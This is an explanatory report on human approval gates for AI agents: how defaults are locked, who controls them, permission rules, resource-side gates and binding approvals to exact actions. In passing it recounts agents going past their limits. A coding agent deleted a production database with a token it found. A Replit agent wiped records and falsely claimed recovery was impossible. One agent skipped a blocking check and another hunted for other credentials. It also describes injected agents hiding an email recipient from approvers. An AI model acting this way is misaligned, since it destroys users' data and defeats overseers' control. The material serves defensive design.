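# Human approval gates for AI agents: how the defaults are locked and who may change them

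## What an approval gate is and what it means to lock one

An approval gate is a point at which the software around an AI agent holds an action the agent has proposed until a person allows or refuses it. Developers and organisations put gates in front of actions that are hard to undo, that reach other people or systems, or that could cause a large loss, such as making payments, sending mass emails or deleting a database. A gate is also a setting. Somebody chose whether it is on or off by default, and somebody may be able to change it later, so an agent that stops for approval today may not stop next month.

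### The agent, the tool call and the software in between

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model only produces text and cannot act on a computer directly, so an ordinary program gives it a list of tools (read a file, run a command, ask a cloud provider to delete a disk) and a format for requesting them. A request in that format is called a tool call, and it contains the name of a tool and details such as which disk to delete. The program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. A long task can involve many rounds of this.

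An approval gate sits between the model's call and its execution. When the model writes "delete this disk", nothing happens to the disk until a separate program acts on the text, and that program can wait for a person's approval. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accordingly lists human approvals among an agent's controls, alongside limits on what the agent may see, use or change, and separately from the model and its instructions.

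### One call, followed through

Suppose an employee of a small firm asks an agent to free some storage space because the cloud bill has grown. The agent first calls a tool that lists the firm's storage volumes (virtual disks). Listing changes nothing, so the software runs the call at once. One large volume holds the customer database, but it has an uninformative name and little recent activity. The agent mistakes it for the remains of an old test and issues a call to delete it.

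The software compares this call with its permission rules, which mark a given kind of action as "allow", "ask" or "deny". Deleting a volume falls under "ask", so the software holds the call before it reaches the cloud provider. It shows the employee the proposed command, the name of the volume and perhaps a line of explanation that the model wrote.

If the employee answers yes, the software sends the request, which deletes the volume, and the agent carries on. If the employee answers no, the software doesn't send it, and the model receives the refusal and can look for space elsewhere. The employee may also not answer right away. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes gates that can wait for months, and advises setting a time limit after which the developer's code passes the request to someone else or rejects it.

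The employee's yes lets one call through. It does not establish that the volume was junk, and if the employee trusts the model's explanation without checking, the firm loses its database even though the gate worked as intended. Some prompts also offer a broader answer, such as "yes, and don't ask again". That answer permits the call and also loosens the rule, so more actions will run without a person's approval from then on. Tightening a rule has the opposite effect. An employee in a hurry can change a setting this way from the prompt, without opening the settings menu.

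A case similar to the example happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, told reporters that a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it unasked. According to Techzine, the agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad rights at the firm's cloud provider, and a single call deleted a storage volume with no confirmation step. Crane said in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that the backups were deleted too. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Nine seconds is too short for a person to notice and intervene, so the safeguard had to be in place before the call, either as a gate or as a token without the right to delete.

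Official advice is fairly consistent in calling for human approval of this kind of action. IMDA gives deleting a database as an example of a step that needs approval even when the agent otherwise works alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies, calls for human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences. Cybersecurity Dive quotes "deletion of critical records" as one of the guidance's examples.

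### Sandboxes, monitoring and instructions

Three other safeguards often sit beside a gate, and people confuse them with it.

A sandbox is a technical boundary on the files, networks and programs an agent can reach, whatever anyone has allowed it to do. If the firm had run its agent in a sandbox with no route to the live systems, the call to delete the customer volume would have failed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for the company's coding agent Codex, makes the same distinction between the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. A sandbox has the great advantage of needing nobody's attention, but it treats a worthless volume and a valuable one alike if both are inside the boundary. Telling them apart takes judgement, which the person at the gate is there to supply.

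The sandbox and the approval gate are not fully independent. In Codex, leaving the sandbox is one of the actions that can trigger an approval request. This is a sensible place for a gate because the agent can work freely inside the sandbox and interrupt someone only when it needs to leave. But a careless approval can remove both protections at once.

Monitoring means watching or recording what an agent does, during or after its work. In the storage example, a log would show which volume was deleted, when, and in whose session, and an alarm might bring an engineer within minutes. This may be all the firm needs if the engineer can reverse the action, but if a deleted database had no backup, the firm can mostly just use monitoring to find out what it lost.

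An instruction is text addressed to the model, such as "never delete anything without asking me first". It looks more like a gate than the other two do, and it is the most dangerous one to mistake for a gate, because it influences what the agent tries but enforces nothing. The model may well comply, but if it does not, no part of the software detects it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, states in its documentation that the program around the model enforces the permission rules and that instructions do not change what that program allows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that, to achieve their objectives, agents may bypass even system-level instructions, the standing orders a developer gives the model.

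The same guidance illustrates the difference with a firm that gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. Narrower permissions would have prevented this. A gate's protection depends on who answers it, so a gate might have prevented this only if the request went to someone else, because the insider would have approved it.

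Instructions are still useful, because an agent with good instructions should propose fewer bad calls, leaving fewer for the person at the gate to catch. But a firm that needs the stop to be certain has to build it into the software. The design criteria of the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency similarly call for constraints that agents cannot bypass.

### Defaults, and why it matters that people keep them

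Every gate has a default, which is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. Most people never open the settings page, and a firm that installs an agent without doing so gets whatever the maker picked.

In *Do users change their settings?*, the usability researcher Jared Spool (2011) reported that nearly all the Microsoft Word users who sent in their settings files had left everything as installed, even though automatic saving was off. When Spool's team asked why, people said that Microsoft must have had a reason. But a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody had replaced them with the intended values. *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar conclusion about people leaving home router settings unchanged.

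A default determines the setting for everyone who doesn't check it, and those who do check it take it as advice. If an agent comes with the approval gate on deletions switched off, a user may reasonably infer that the maker thought the gate unnecessary, when the maker may not have considered it.

The exceptions in Spool's sample were programmers and designers, who almost always changed their settings, often a large share of them. Programmers are also the natural users of coding agents, so a cautious default probably protects them less than it would other users, and more depends on whether they can change it.

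### Three strengths of setting

A default's value is separate from how firmly it is set. Ordinary software has long offered administrators three levels of firmness, and Mozilla's *Customize Firefox using AutoConfig*, a guide for organisations that manage the Firefox browser, describes all three clearly.

The weakest is a suggestion, a value that the administrator supplies and the user can permanently change. In the storage example, the gate on deleting volumes is on when the employee first starts the agent. The employee finds the prompts tiresome and turns the gate off, and it stays off.

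A starting value that the software restores at each launch is somewhat stronger. The employee can still turn the gate off for an afternoon, but it comes back on the next time the agent starts. This protects against someone turning the gate off for a good reason and forgetting to turn it back on. It doesn't stop the agent from deleting something that afternoon, and it helps little if a session runs for weeks without a restart.

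A lock is a setting that the user cannot loosen. Firefox usually greys out the control for a locked setting, which shows the user that someone else controls it. Google's Chrome browser lets administrators either enforce a policy or set a default that users can change. Agent products have adopted the same distinction. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which users can change, though their changes last only until the next launch.

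Only people or programs above a stated level of authority can loosen a locked default. For example, if an administrator locks the approval gate on deletions, an employee cannot switch it off, but the administrator still can. Describing a default as "locked" is therefore not very informative unless the reader knows what that level is and who is above it.

A lock also needs to stop employees from loosening a gate while still letting them tighten it, since making the agent ask more often puts nobody's database at risk. Anthropic, for instance, lets users of Claude Code add restrictions to those their organisation imposes. When settings from several people conflict, the software needs a fixed order of precedence.

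### Who may hold authority over a gate

Up to six parties can have a hand in the setting.

The AI company that makes the model or agent product decides which gates exist, what state they start in and which of them can be locked. It can also revise those decisions after people have come to rely on them, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it changed a default in Claude Code. An application developer, a person or firm that builds its own agent on an AI company's model, may have to write the gate from scratch. If the developer of a storage agent never adds an approval step before deletion, no one else can switch one on.

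The organisation that uses the agent decides how much risk it will accept, and its administrator turns that decision into settings on people's machines. These are separate roles, though they are easy to treat as one. If management decides that no agent may delete customer data without approval, the data is no safer until an administrator deploys the rule. An administrator who is technically able to lift a lock may also lack the authority to do so.

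The user gives the agent its tasks, usually answers its approval prompts, and can change any setting that nobody has locked. Answering prompts and changing settings are separate powers, so a firm may want its employees to approve individual deletions but not to be able to turn off the approval prompt.

An agent may be able to change its own gate, even though nobody would normally give it the authority to do so. Settings are often stored in files, and many agents can edit files. An agent that can edit the file containing its permission rules can loosen them, either because it misunderstood a task or because somebody planted an instruction in a document it read. Makers therefore try to prevent agents from changing these settings. In its default sandbox, OpenAI's Codex can write to the user's project but can only read the folder there that holds its own configuration. Someone who works alone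 with an agent has all the human authority over its settings and can undo any lock they set, but a lock can still be useful because it may stop the agent from changing them.

There are three questions to ask of any gate: whether it stops the right actions, whether the reviewer catches the bad ones or approves everything, and who can switch it off. On the first question, a gate on deleting volumes is not much use if the agent can empty the same volume file by file without approval.

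## Which actions should wait for a person

People who design approval gates try to sort an agent's actions by their effects, because a firm cares about what happens to its data, money and customers. But software can't observe an effect before it happens, so designers have to use something the software can check in advance, such as the type of tool or the wording of a command, and these predict the effect imperfectly.

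### What makes an action consequential

Most schemes start with whether an action can be undone. If an agent edits a file in a project under version control, the user can review the change afterwards and restore the earlier version. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason such edits need no review in auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user.

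Reversibility can be hard to judge in the moment. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture on controlling agents, describes a July 2025 case in which an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The agent then told the user that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. An agent's judgment of whether its action can be undone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to ask for approval. Somebody should find out beforehand what the system keeps after a deletion, and for how long.

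Whether an action should wait for a person also depends on how far it reaches beyond the agent's own workspace. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. An action can also affect things outside the workspace without destroying anything. Another agent in the log prepared to share a debugging script by posting it on an outside website. If the script is confidential, deleting the post later won't help much once strangers have copied it.

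The money or data at stake determines how large the loss can be. A $5 refund and a $50,000 transfer may go through the same payment tool, so a firm may prefer to base the approval gate on the amount rather than apply it to every payment.

Losses to other people need separate attention because the person approving the action may not notice them. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague, who would not have seen the approval prompt.

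The last common test is whether the user asked for this exact action. Anthropic instructs its model reviewer to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. This is probably the hardest test to apply. In most of the reviewer's mistakes that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action.

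Some actions should wait for a person even if they pass most of these tests. Switching off a log, for example, destroys nothing and is easy to reverse, but it hides whatever the agent does next. Anthropic's default list of actions to block includes disabling logging and changing the agent's own permission settings.

The UT Austin lecture combines several of the tests into five tiers. Reading and inspecting run automatically, and so do reversible edits in the agent's own workspace. The software notifies people about shared but reversible work, such as a draft colleagues can see. A person must approve the exact action before the agent sends email, publishes grades or releases software. Deleting data or replacing a master key needs two people, or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

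### A decision rule, with numbers

These tests say which actions are worse than others, but not where to draw the line. A simple rule for that is to ask when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the unrecoverable loss if it is, d is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and c is the burden of asking. Letting the action run causes an average loss of p × L, and asking first prevents a share d of that loss.

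Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 of the deletions an agent proposes is harmful and that a harmful one costs the firm $50,000. Without a gate, deletions cost the firm $50 each on average. If a reviewer stops half of the harmful ones, asking for approval saves $25 per deletion. Each prompt takes $2 of the reviewer's time, so the firm should ask. If the firm has a backup that cuts the unrecoverable loss to $500, the same prompt saves only $0.25, an eighth of what it costs, and the firm should let the deletions run without approval.

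Nobody knows p or d precisely, but precision matters less when the potential loss is large. In the case without a backup, asking is worthwhile if more than one deletion in 12,500 is harmful or, keeping the original p, if the reviewer stops more than 4% of the harmful ones. The firm would have to be very wrong about its agent or its reviewer for asking to be the wrong choice. The estimates matter more for losses near the break-even point, which is $4,000 with p and d as above.

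Most of the tests in the previous section estimate L. Whether the user asked for the exact action mainly affects p, the chance of harm. If the employee typed the volume's name and the agent's call contains the same name, p might be one in 100,000, and asking is again worth only $0.25, even without a backup.

The rule fails if the firm applies it to each call separately. Suppose the agent empties the $50,000 volume by deleting 1,000 files worth $50 each. A prompt for one file is worth two and a half cents, so the agent would never have to ask. But if the agent has mistaken the customer database for junk, that mistake applies to every file, and the chance of losing all $50,000 is still one in 1,000. The gate has to treat the deletions as one action, for example by requiring approval when the agent has deleted more than a certain number of files.

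A reviewer who stops half of the harmful deletions still leaves an average loss of $25 per deletion. A second reviewer who independently stops half of the rest saves another $12.50 and costs another $2, which is a decent argument for the two-person requirement in the lecture's top tier. The saving is smaller if each reviewer assumes that the other has checked. If the remaining loss is more than the firm gains from having an agent delete volumes at all, the right setting is "deny" rather than "ask".

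The rule's main omission is that d may fall as prompts are added, because people who approve routine requests all day stop reading them closely. Suppose the firm gates many actions whose prompts are worth $0.25 each. It loses $1.75 on every prompt, and if the added prompts also lower d from 0.5 to 0.2, the value of the prompt for deleting a volume without a backup falls from $25 to $10. Companies have begun to measure how well reviewers do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, for example, draws on a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers.

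Some actions should wait for a person regardless of the calculation. Accepting a website's terms of service rarely does much harm, but the agent asks in order to get a particular person's consent, which it cannot supply by guessing.

### Sorting by tool: GitLab

No product computes p × L × d for each action, so developers use signs of danger that are easier to check. GitLab, a platform where firms store code and release software, sorts actions by tool. Before version 19.1, once someone had approved an agent for a project, it could use any of its tools, including destructive ones, without further review, according to the GitLab release notes. Version 19.1 introduced a test release of a system that gives each tool one of three labels, each with its own default. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, in a copy from July 2026, lists the following defaults.

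| Label | What the tool does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieves or displays information | Always Allow |
| Write | Creates or modifies something | Always Ask |
| Delete | Deletes or irreversibly removes something | Always Ask |

"Always Ask" pauses the agent and shows the user a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. A third mode, "Always Deny", hides the tool from the agent. People with sufficient rights can change the mode for each tool.

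The main advantage of labeling tools is that the policy is predictable. A tool's label doesn't depend on what the model writes or how anyone interprets a particular request, and an administrator can read the whole policy in a few minutes.

The labels are coarse, though. *Agent tool governance* puts fixing a typo in a task description in the same category as merging new code into the live product. Setting modes tool by tool helps only if the tools are narrow, and some aren't. According to GitLab's *New MCP tools help platform teams scale automation* (2026), one tool in version 19.4 can both comment on a proposed code change and approve it. An administrator who sets that tool to "Always Allow" so that agents can comment freely also allows them to approve code.

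Reading can also be harmful. One agent in Anthropic's incident log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Because every step of that search was a read, a gate on writing and deleting would have stopped the agent later, if at all, when it used a token it should never have had.

GitLab also doesn't apply the rules everywhere. According to the July page, they have no effect on automated jobs that run on GitLab's "runners", the machines that build and test code. On 4 December 2026, a GitLab rollout ticket still listed enforcement in code editors, the command line and chat as off by default. The documentation also says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow", which is hard to reconcile with the table. A firm that relies on the defaults should try a harmless write to see whether the card appears.

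### Judging each step: Gemini

Labels on tools are of little use for an agent that operates a computer through the screen, because the same kind of click may open a menu or send a payment. Google offers developers such an agent through the Computer Use tool for its Gemini models. The developer's program sends the model a screenshot, the model returns an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the program carries it out and sends back a new screenshot.

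As of September 2026, Google therefore has an internal safety system that can classify each proposed action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked. The developer's program is supposed to carry out allowed actions, ask the user to confirm those that require it, and stop at blocked ones. Seven categories guide the decision: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files and other data, cookie and privacy prompts, and legal terms. Developers can switch off some categories, but Google warns that the system may still require confirmation.

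Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* gives an example in which a website requires the agent to tick a box labelled "I'm not a robot". The system marks this click as requiring confirmation and attaches an explanation for the user. A rule based only on the type of action couldn't have distinguished it from any other click.

This flexibility makes the sorting depend on a judgement, which may be wrong, about what is on the screen. Only testing can show how often the tool flags the right steps. Google describes it as a preview that may contain errors, and advises developers not to use it for critical decisions or where nobody could correct a serious error.

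Google's system also only classifies the action, so the developer's program has to pause it for confirmation. Google Cloud tells developers that they must ask the user and that the terms of service forbid bypassing a confirmation request, but a contract term doesn't make a program stop. Google Cloud's sample code waits for the user to type yes or no. The equivalent Python function in the Gemini documentation displays the explanation and returns "continue" without waiting for an answer. It is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have a gate that approves everything.

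Google's sample instructions tell the model to do all the preparation, such as filling in the form or writing the message, and to ask just before the final irreversible step. If the task is to send money, the agent enters the recipient and the amount, then asks before pressing "Send". This is better than asking at the start, when the details don't exist yet, or at every field. In the decision rule, it lowers c because there is one prompt instead of several, and it probably raises d because the reviewer can see exactly what is about to happen. Because these are instructions to a model, they don't enforce anything by themselves.

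### Matching the text of a command

Coding agents do much of their work by typing commands into a shell, the text interface to a computer. A single shell tool can list, delete or upload files, so a label on the tool is again of little use. In May 2026, Claude Code by default required approval for shell commands and file changes but not for reading files, according to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Users and administrators can refine this with rules that allow, deny or require approval for commands matching a text pattern.

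As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. For example, if an "ask" rule covers every command of a program and an "allow" rule covers one particular use of it, the user still gets a prompt for that use. An "ask" rule of this kind also prompts the user in auto mode, where the model reviewer handles most other decisions, so users can require human approval for a few selected actions.

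A pattern can miss an action it was meant to catch, because the same action can be written in more than one way. Suppose a firm requires approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code to a shared server. The software compares the command's text with the rule and does not work out what the command will do. Programs usually accept a request in several equivalent forms, so a command can upload the code without beginning with those two words. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

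This can happen without anyone trying to get round the rule. When a check blocked another agent in Anthropic's log from releasing some software, the agent retried the command with an option that skipped the check. A model that treats a refusal as one more technical obstacle may well find a form of the command that the rule's writer didn't think of.

When a rule fails to match a command it was meant to cover, the consequences depend on the kind of rule. One of Anthropic's examples is an "allow" rule meant to let the agent download from addresses beginning "http://github.com". It doesn't match the site's "https" addresses, so the user gets an unnecessary prompt. When a "deny" or "ask" rule fails to match, the outcome depends on the default for unmatched commands. If the default is to ask, the person still sees the action. If the user has chosen a looser permission mode, the action may run without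 a prompt. A list of permitted commands with "ask" as the fallback is therefore much safer than a list of forbidden commands with "allow" as the fallback, though it produces more prompts.

"Allow" rules can also be too broad. Some programs exist to run other programs, so allowing one of them in effect allows anything. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops the broad rules of this type that Anthropic knows about, but Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

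Claude Code reduces the problem somewhat by splitting a chain of commands and checking each part. In manual mode, it also prompts for approval when it cannot fully parse a command. But text matching is still best suited to catching the commands an agent ordinarily uses. A firm that must be certain no code leaves the machine should use a sandbox or put the control on the server that receives the code.

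### Gating at the resource

A gate at the agent is part of the agent's own software and checks the calls that pass through it. A gate at the resource is part of the database, payment service or cloud provider, and holds a request until someone confirms it. The gate at the resource works regardless of which agent sent the request, or whether an agent sent it at all.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 illustrates the difference. The coding agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It used the token to send a deletion request directly to the API of the cloud provider, Railway. In a post quoted in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway had not even required anyone to type "DELETE".

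Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, largely agrees on how the deletion happened. Abdelwahab explained that a volume deletion through this interface took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. A customer who deleted the same volume by hand on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway also offered tokens with narrower rights than the one the agent found, but Abdelwahab admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which to pick.

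The accounts differ more on what PocketOS lost. Crane said that the newest recoverable backup was three months old and that the reservations made since then were gone. Railway later told Live Science that it had restored the data. Both statements may have been honest when they were made. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion also made the customer's backups look unavailable, while Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site. The damage seems to have been a long outage rather than a permanent loss, but Crane could not tell that from the screen. A reviewer would have found it just as hard to estimate L in advance.

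This request would have been hard to catch with a gate at the agent, because the agent sent it with a general-purpose program for web requests, which developers constantly use for harmless things. Requiring approval for every use of that program would have produced too many prompts, and anyone writing a narrower rule would have had to anticipate how the agent would word this request. At Railway's end the request was unambiguous, because it named the operation for deleting a volume.

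Railway responded by changing the resource. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the programming interface now take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on the website. The delay lowers L instead of relying on d, much as the backup did in the worked example. It is not an approval gate, because nobody has to approve the deletion, and so it takes none of the user's attention. However, somebody must still notice the deletion within two days, and the delay doesn't make up for the hours a live service is down.

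A delay was probably also easier to introduce than a confirmation step. As Abdelwahab pointed out, automated scripts rely on the interface carrying out authorised requests, and a script can't handle a prompt that its programmer didn't expect. Requiring the word "DELETE" wouldn't have helped much either, because an agent can type it as easily as a person can. A confirmation step is a real gate only if the resource requires a person to respond through a channel that the agent can't use, as when a bank sends a code to a customer's phone.

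GitLab has moved part of its own system in this direction. Its September 2026 release opened many more functions to outside agents through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, agents can read without a prompt but must wait for a reviewer before writing, merging or deleting. KIberblick's *GitLab 19.6* (2026) reports that GitLab's server has itself enforced blocks on particular tools since version 19.6, released on 19 November 2026. A firm whose employees use several agents therefore doesn't have to rely on each agent's software to apply the blocks.

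Gates at the resource also catch actions that the agent's permission rules don't cover. The UT Austin lecture gives the example of a grading program that runs on a schedule and publishes marks through a university's course system. Once the program is running, its requests are not tool calls, so no approval prompt appears unless its developer builds one or the course system requires one.

But a resource has very little information about the task. Railway could tell that the request would delete a volume, but not that the user had never asked for a deletion. The agent's software has access to the conversation, so it can compare the action with what the user wanted. For an action as serious as deleting a live database, a firm has good reason to want both a gate at the agent and a gate or delay at the resource.

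## What happens between the request and the action

Once a permission rule has marked an action as "ask", the software has to get a meaningful answer and apply it to the right action. In a complete approval, the agent prepares an exact proposal, and the software freezes it, finds the right person and shows it to them. After the person decides, the software checks that nothing has changed, the action runs, and the software keeps a record. Many products leave out some of these steps, and their users may not notice because they still see a prompt and click "yes".

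In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky imagines an employee whose agent is trying to buy replacement machinery. Suppose the order is for four pumps at $3,000 each (the figures are invented), to be delivered to the firm's own plant.

### An exact proposal, frozen

Before it asks for approval, the agent has to settle the supplier, the quantity, the total, the delivery address and the account to be charged. If it asks the employee to approve only a goal, such as "replace the worn pumps", it fills in these details after the employee has said yes. In UT Austin's lecture, the software also checks a proposal against the firm's policy before a person sees it. If the agent may not buy machinery at all, nobody should have to review the request.

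The software then stores a copy of the proposal where the agent can't edit it and computes a digest, a short string that identifies the exact request. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, changing one digit of the text gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. Without this step, the employee's approval would apply to whatever the order says when the agent places it.

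The software has to put the request into a standard form first, or harmless differences such as the order of the fields would change the digest. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) built an approval system that does this with steps such as writing out file paths in full and putting email addresses in lower case.

A digest covers only what is in the request. If the request is to "order the items in this spreadsheet", somebody can edit the spreadsheet without changing the digest, so the request needs to include a digest of the spreadsheet too. OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that can run commands on its user's computer, does part of this. Its documentation, *Exec approvals*, says that OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command and folder, and tries to tie it to one script file as well. If that file changes before the command runs, OpenClaw blocks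 the command. The documentation calls this a best effort, and a script may load other files that the check doesn't cover.

### The right person, and what they see

The person who approves a $12,000 order for pumps should have the authority to spend that much, and preferably shouldn't be the employee who wanted them. Software often checks much less. OpenClaw treats everyone who can sign in to the same installation as a trusted operator, and its documentation warns that command approvals don't separate one user's authority from another's. Kodathala and colleagues describe a security exercise in which an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The person who had requested the reset gave both confirmations, and that person was not the agent's owner. Developers can require more than one approver for serious actions. For example, a sample from a Microsoft toolkit requires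 two approvals to delete a user's record.

The person also needs an accurate description of the action, and in many products the agent writes that description. In one case tested by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss, and an attacker who controls the agent adds a hidden copy to another address. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which left out the hidden copy, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card that separate software had built from the actual call. The researchers had no data on people, but a person who reads only the agent's description can't see the extra recipient either.

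*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar card built for agents that operate a web browser. The software reads the recipient and the amount from the form the agent is about to submit and displays them in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't alter them. It also shows whether the details came from the user's instructions or from the page. In a test with 24 scenarios, attackers succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without the card, depending on the model, and never with it. A program acted as the user, so the test is evidence that the card is accurate but provides little evidence about whether people would read it.

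For the pump order, the card should show the supplier, quantity, total, address and paying account. The agent's own explanation can still be useful because it may include a reason that the order details don't. Kodathala and colleagues keep it on the card but collapse it and label it untrusted.

### The decision

As of 31 October 2026, Claude Code users could attach a comment to most answers to approval requests, according to Anthropic. If a user refuses with a comment, the model receives it as the reason and keeps working, but the agent normally stops if there is no comment.

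The model receives a comment on an approval only after the action has run, so an employee who typed "yes, but only two pumps" at a prompt like this would have bought four. To change an order, the employee has to refuse it and have the agent prepare a new one, with its own digest.

### Checking again before the action runs

In Tsipursky's example, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet two minutes after the employee approves the purchase. The new version has a larger quantity and a different delivery address.

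| Detail | Approved at 10:00 | About to run at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 4 | 40 |
| Total | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| Delivery address | The firm's plant | A warehouse in another city |
| Digest (invented, shortened) | 7c1e… | b904… |

The software computes the digest again just before it sends the order. The two digests don't match, so it blocks the order and the approval lapses. If the firm still wants 40 pumps, somebody has to approve the new order. A gate that stored only "approved: yes" would have let the larger order through.

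European payment law contains a similar rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires the code that authorises an online payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code. In the example, the jump to $120,000 would invalidate the code, but a change to the delivery address alone would not. An approval for a purchase therefore has to cover more than the amount and the payee.

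The firm has to decide which details the digest covers. If it covers everything, correcting a typo in the delivery note cancels the approval and the reviewer gets another prompt. But if it leaves out the delivery address, the address can change after approval and the pumps can go to the wrong city.

Some designs don't rely on the agent to send the right order again. The system that Kodathala and colleagues built runs its own stored copy of the approved request and rejects any different details the agent sends. This protects against a changed order, but it doesn't help if circumstances have changed, for example if a colleague has bought the same pumps in the meantime. In UT Austin's lecture, the request itself therefore states the conditions that must still hold when it is carried out. In the lecture's example, the software may publish a make-up quiz only if no student has attempted it yet,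 and it checks this again just before publishing.

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the software libraries on which developers build agents. They could measure this binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the person had approved, four allowed the action to change after approval, and one resisted some changes but not others. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it rejects a paused run that resumes with different details. The audit describes the defaults, and a careful developer can add the missing checks, but one who has seen the pause work in a demonstration has little reason to suspect that any are missing.

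### Running once and keeping a record

An approval should also work only once. Developers usually arrange this by giving each approval a random number, which the software marks as used when the action runs. In five of the mechanisms in the audit, the same approval could run an action twice if somebody restored the agent to an earlier saved state and resumed it. A firm might do that after a crash and end up with eight pumps instead of the four it approved.

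UT Austin's lecture calls the record a receipt. It holds the digest, who approved the action, the conditions that the software rechecked, and the result in the outside system, such as the supplier's order number. The result matters because an agent's own account may be wrong, as when the Replit agent wrongly told its user that the deleted data could not be recovered. Without a receipt, a firm that receives 40 pumps can't tell whether the employee approved 40 or the order changed afterwards.

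Kodathala and colleagues conclude that none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes typically store an approval as an unsigned flag, which anyone who can edit the stored data could set. A firm also needs a separate log of changes to the gate itself.

### How far one approval reaches

The answer the employee chose determines whether the approval also covers the next order. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, found that most of the 15 systems it compared request approval for each command or call, while some request it by type of tool. Many prompts also offer a broader approval than a plain yes.

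In the October 2026 version of Claude Code, a plain "Yes" approves one action. Approval for file edits can last until the session ends. For shell commands, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that also applies to future sessions in the same project. In Anthropic's example, the command is "npm test", which runs a project's tests, and the saved rule is "npm test *", where the star stands for any further text.

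Such a rule fixes only the wording of the command. The tests are files that the agent may be editing, so a command somebody approved in March may do something different in June. A digest of the files would reveal the change, but the rule doesn't include one.

A saved rule is in effect a standing permission. The gate stays on, but no person reviews the actions that match the rule. In the decision rule, d drops to zero, and the user no longer has to spend time on each prompt. That trade is worthwhile for running tests. But the user saves the rule while looking at one action, and it will also cover later actions whose potential loss may be much larger. If an employee saves a rule for "orders from this supplier" after buying $200 worth of filters, a later order for 40 pumps from that supplier will go through without a prompt.

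Claude Code limits this to some extent. It offers the broader answers only when the prompt can show everything they would allow. Otherwise, the user can approve only the single action. In auto mode, the model reviewer also interprets approvals in the conversation narrowly. According to Anthropic, the user has to name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared copy of some code) doesn't count as approval, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval that names the branch covers one push, unless the user makes clear that it covers later pushes too.

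Limits on what a standing permission covers would help more. In the system that Kodathala and colleagues built, a user can tick "allow similar", but the software keeps every detail fixed, including the recipient, except for some free text and the amount, which is capped. The permission also has an expiry date and limits on the number of uses and the total, and it applies to one tool in one session. Under this permission, the agent could order more of the same filters during the session, but an order for pumps would still need the user's approval.

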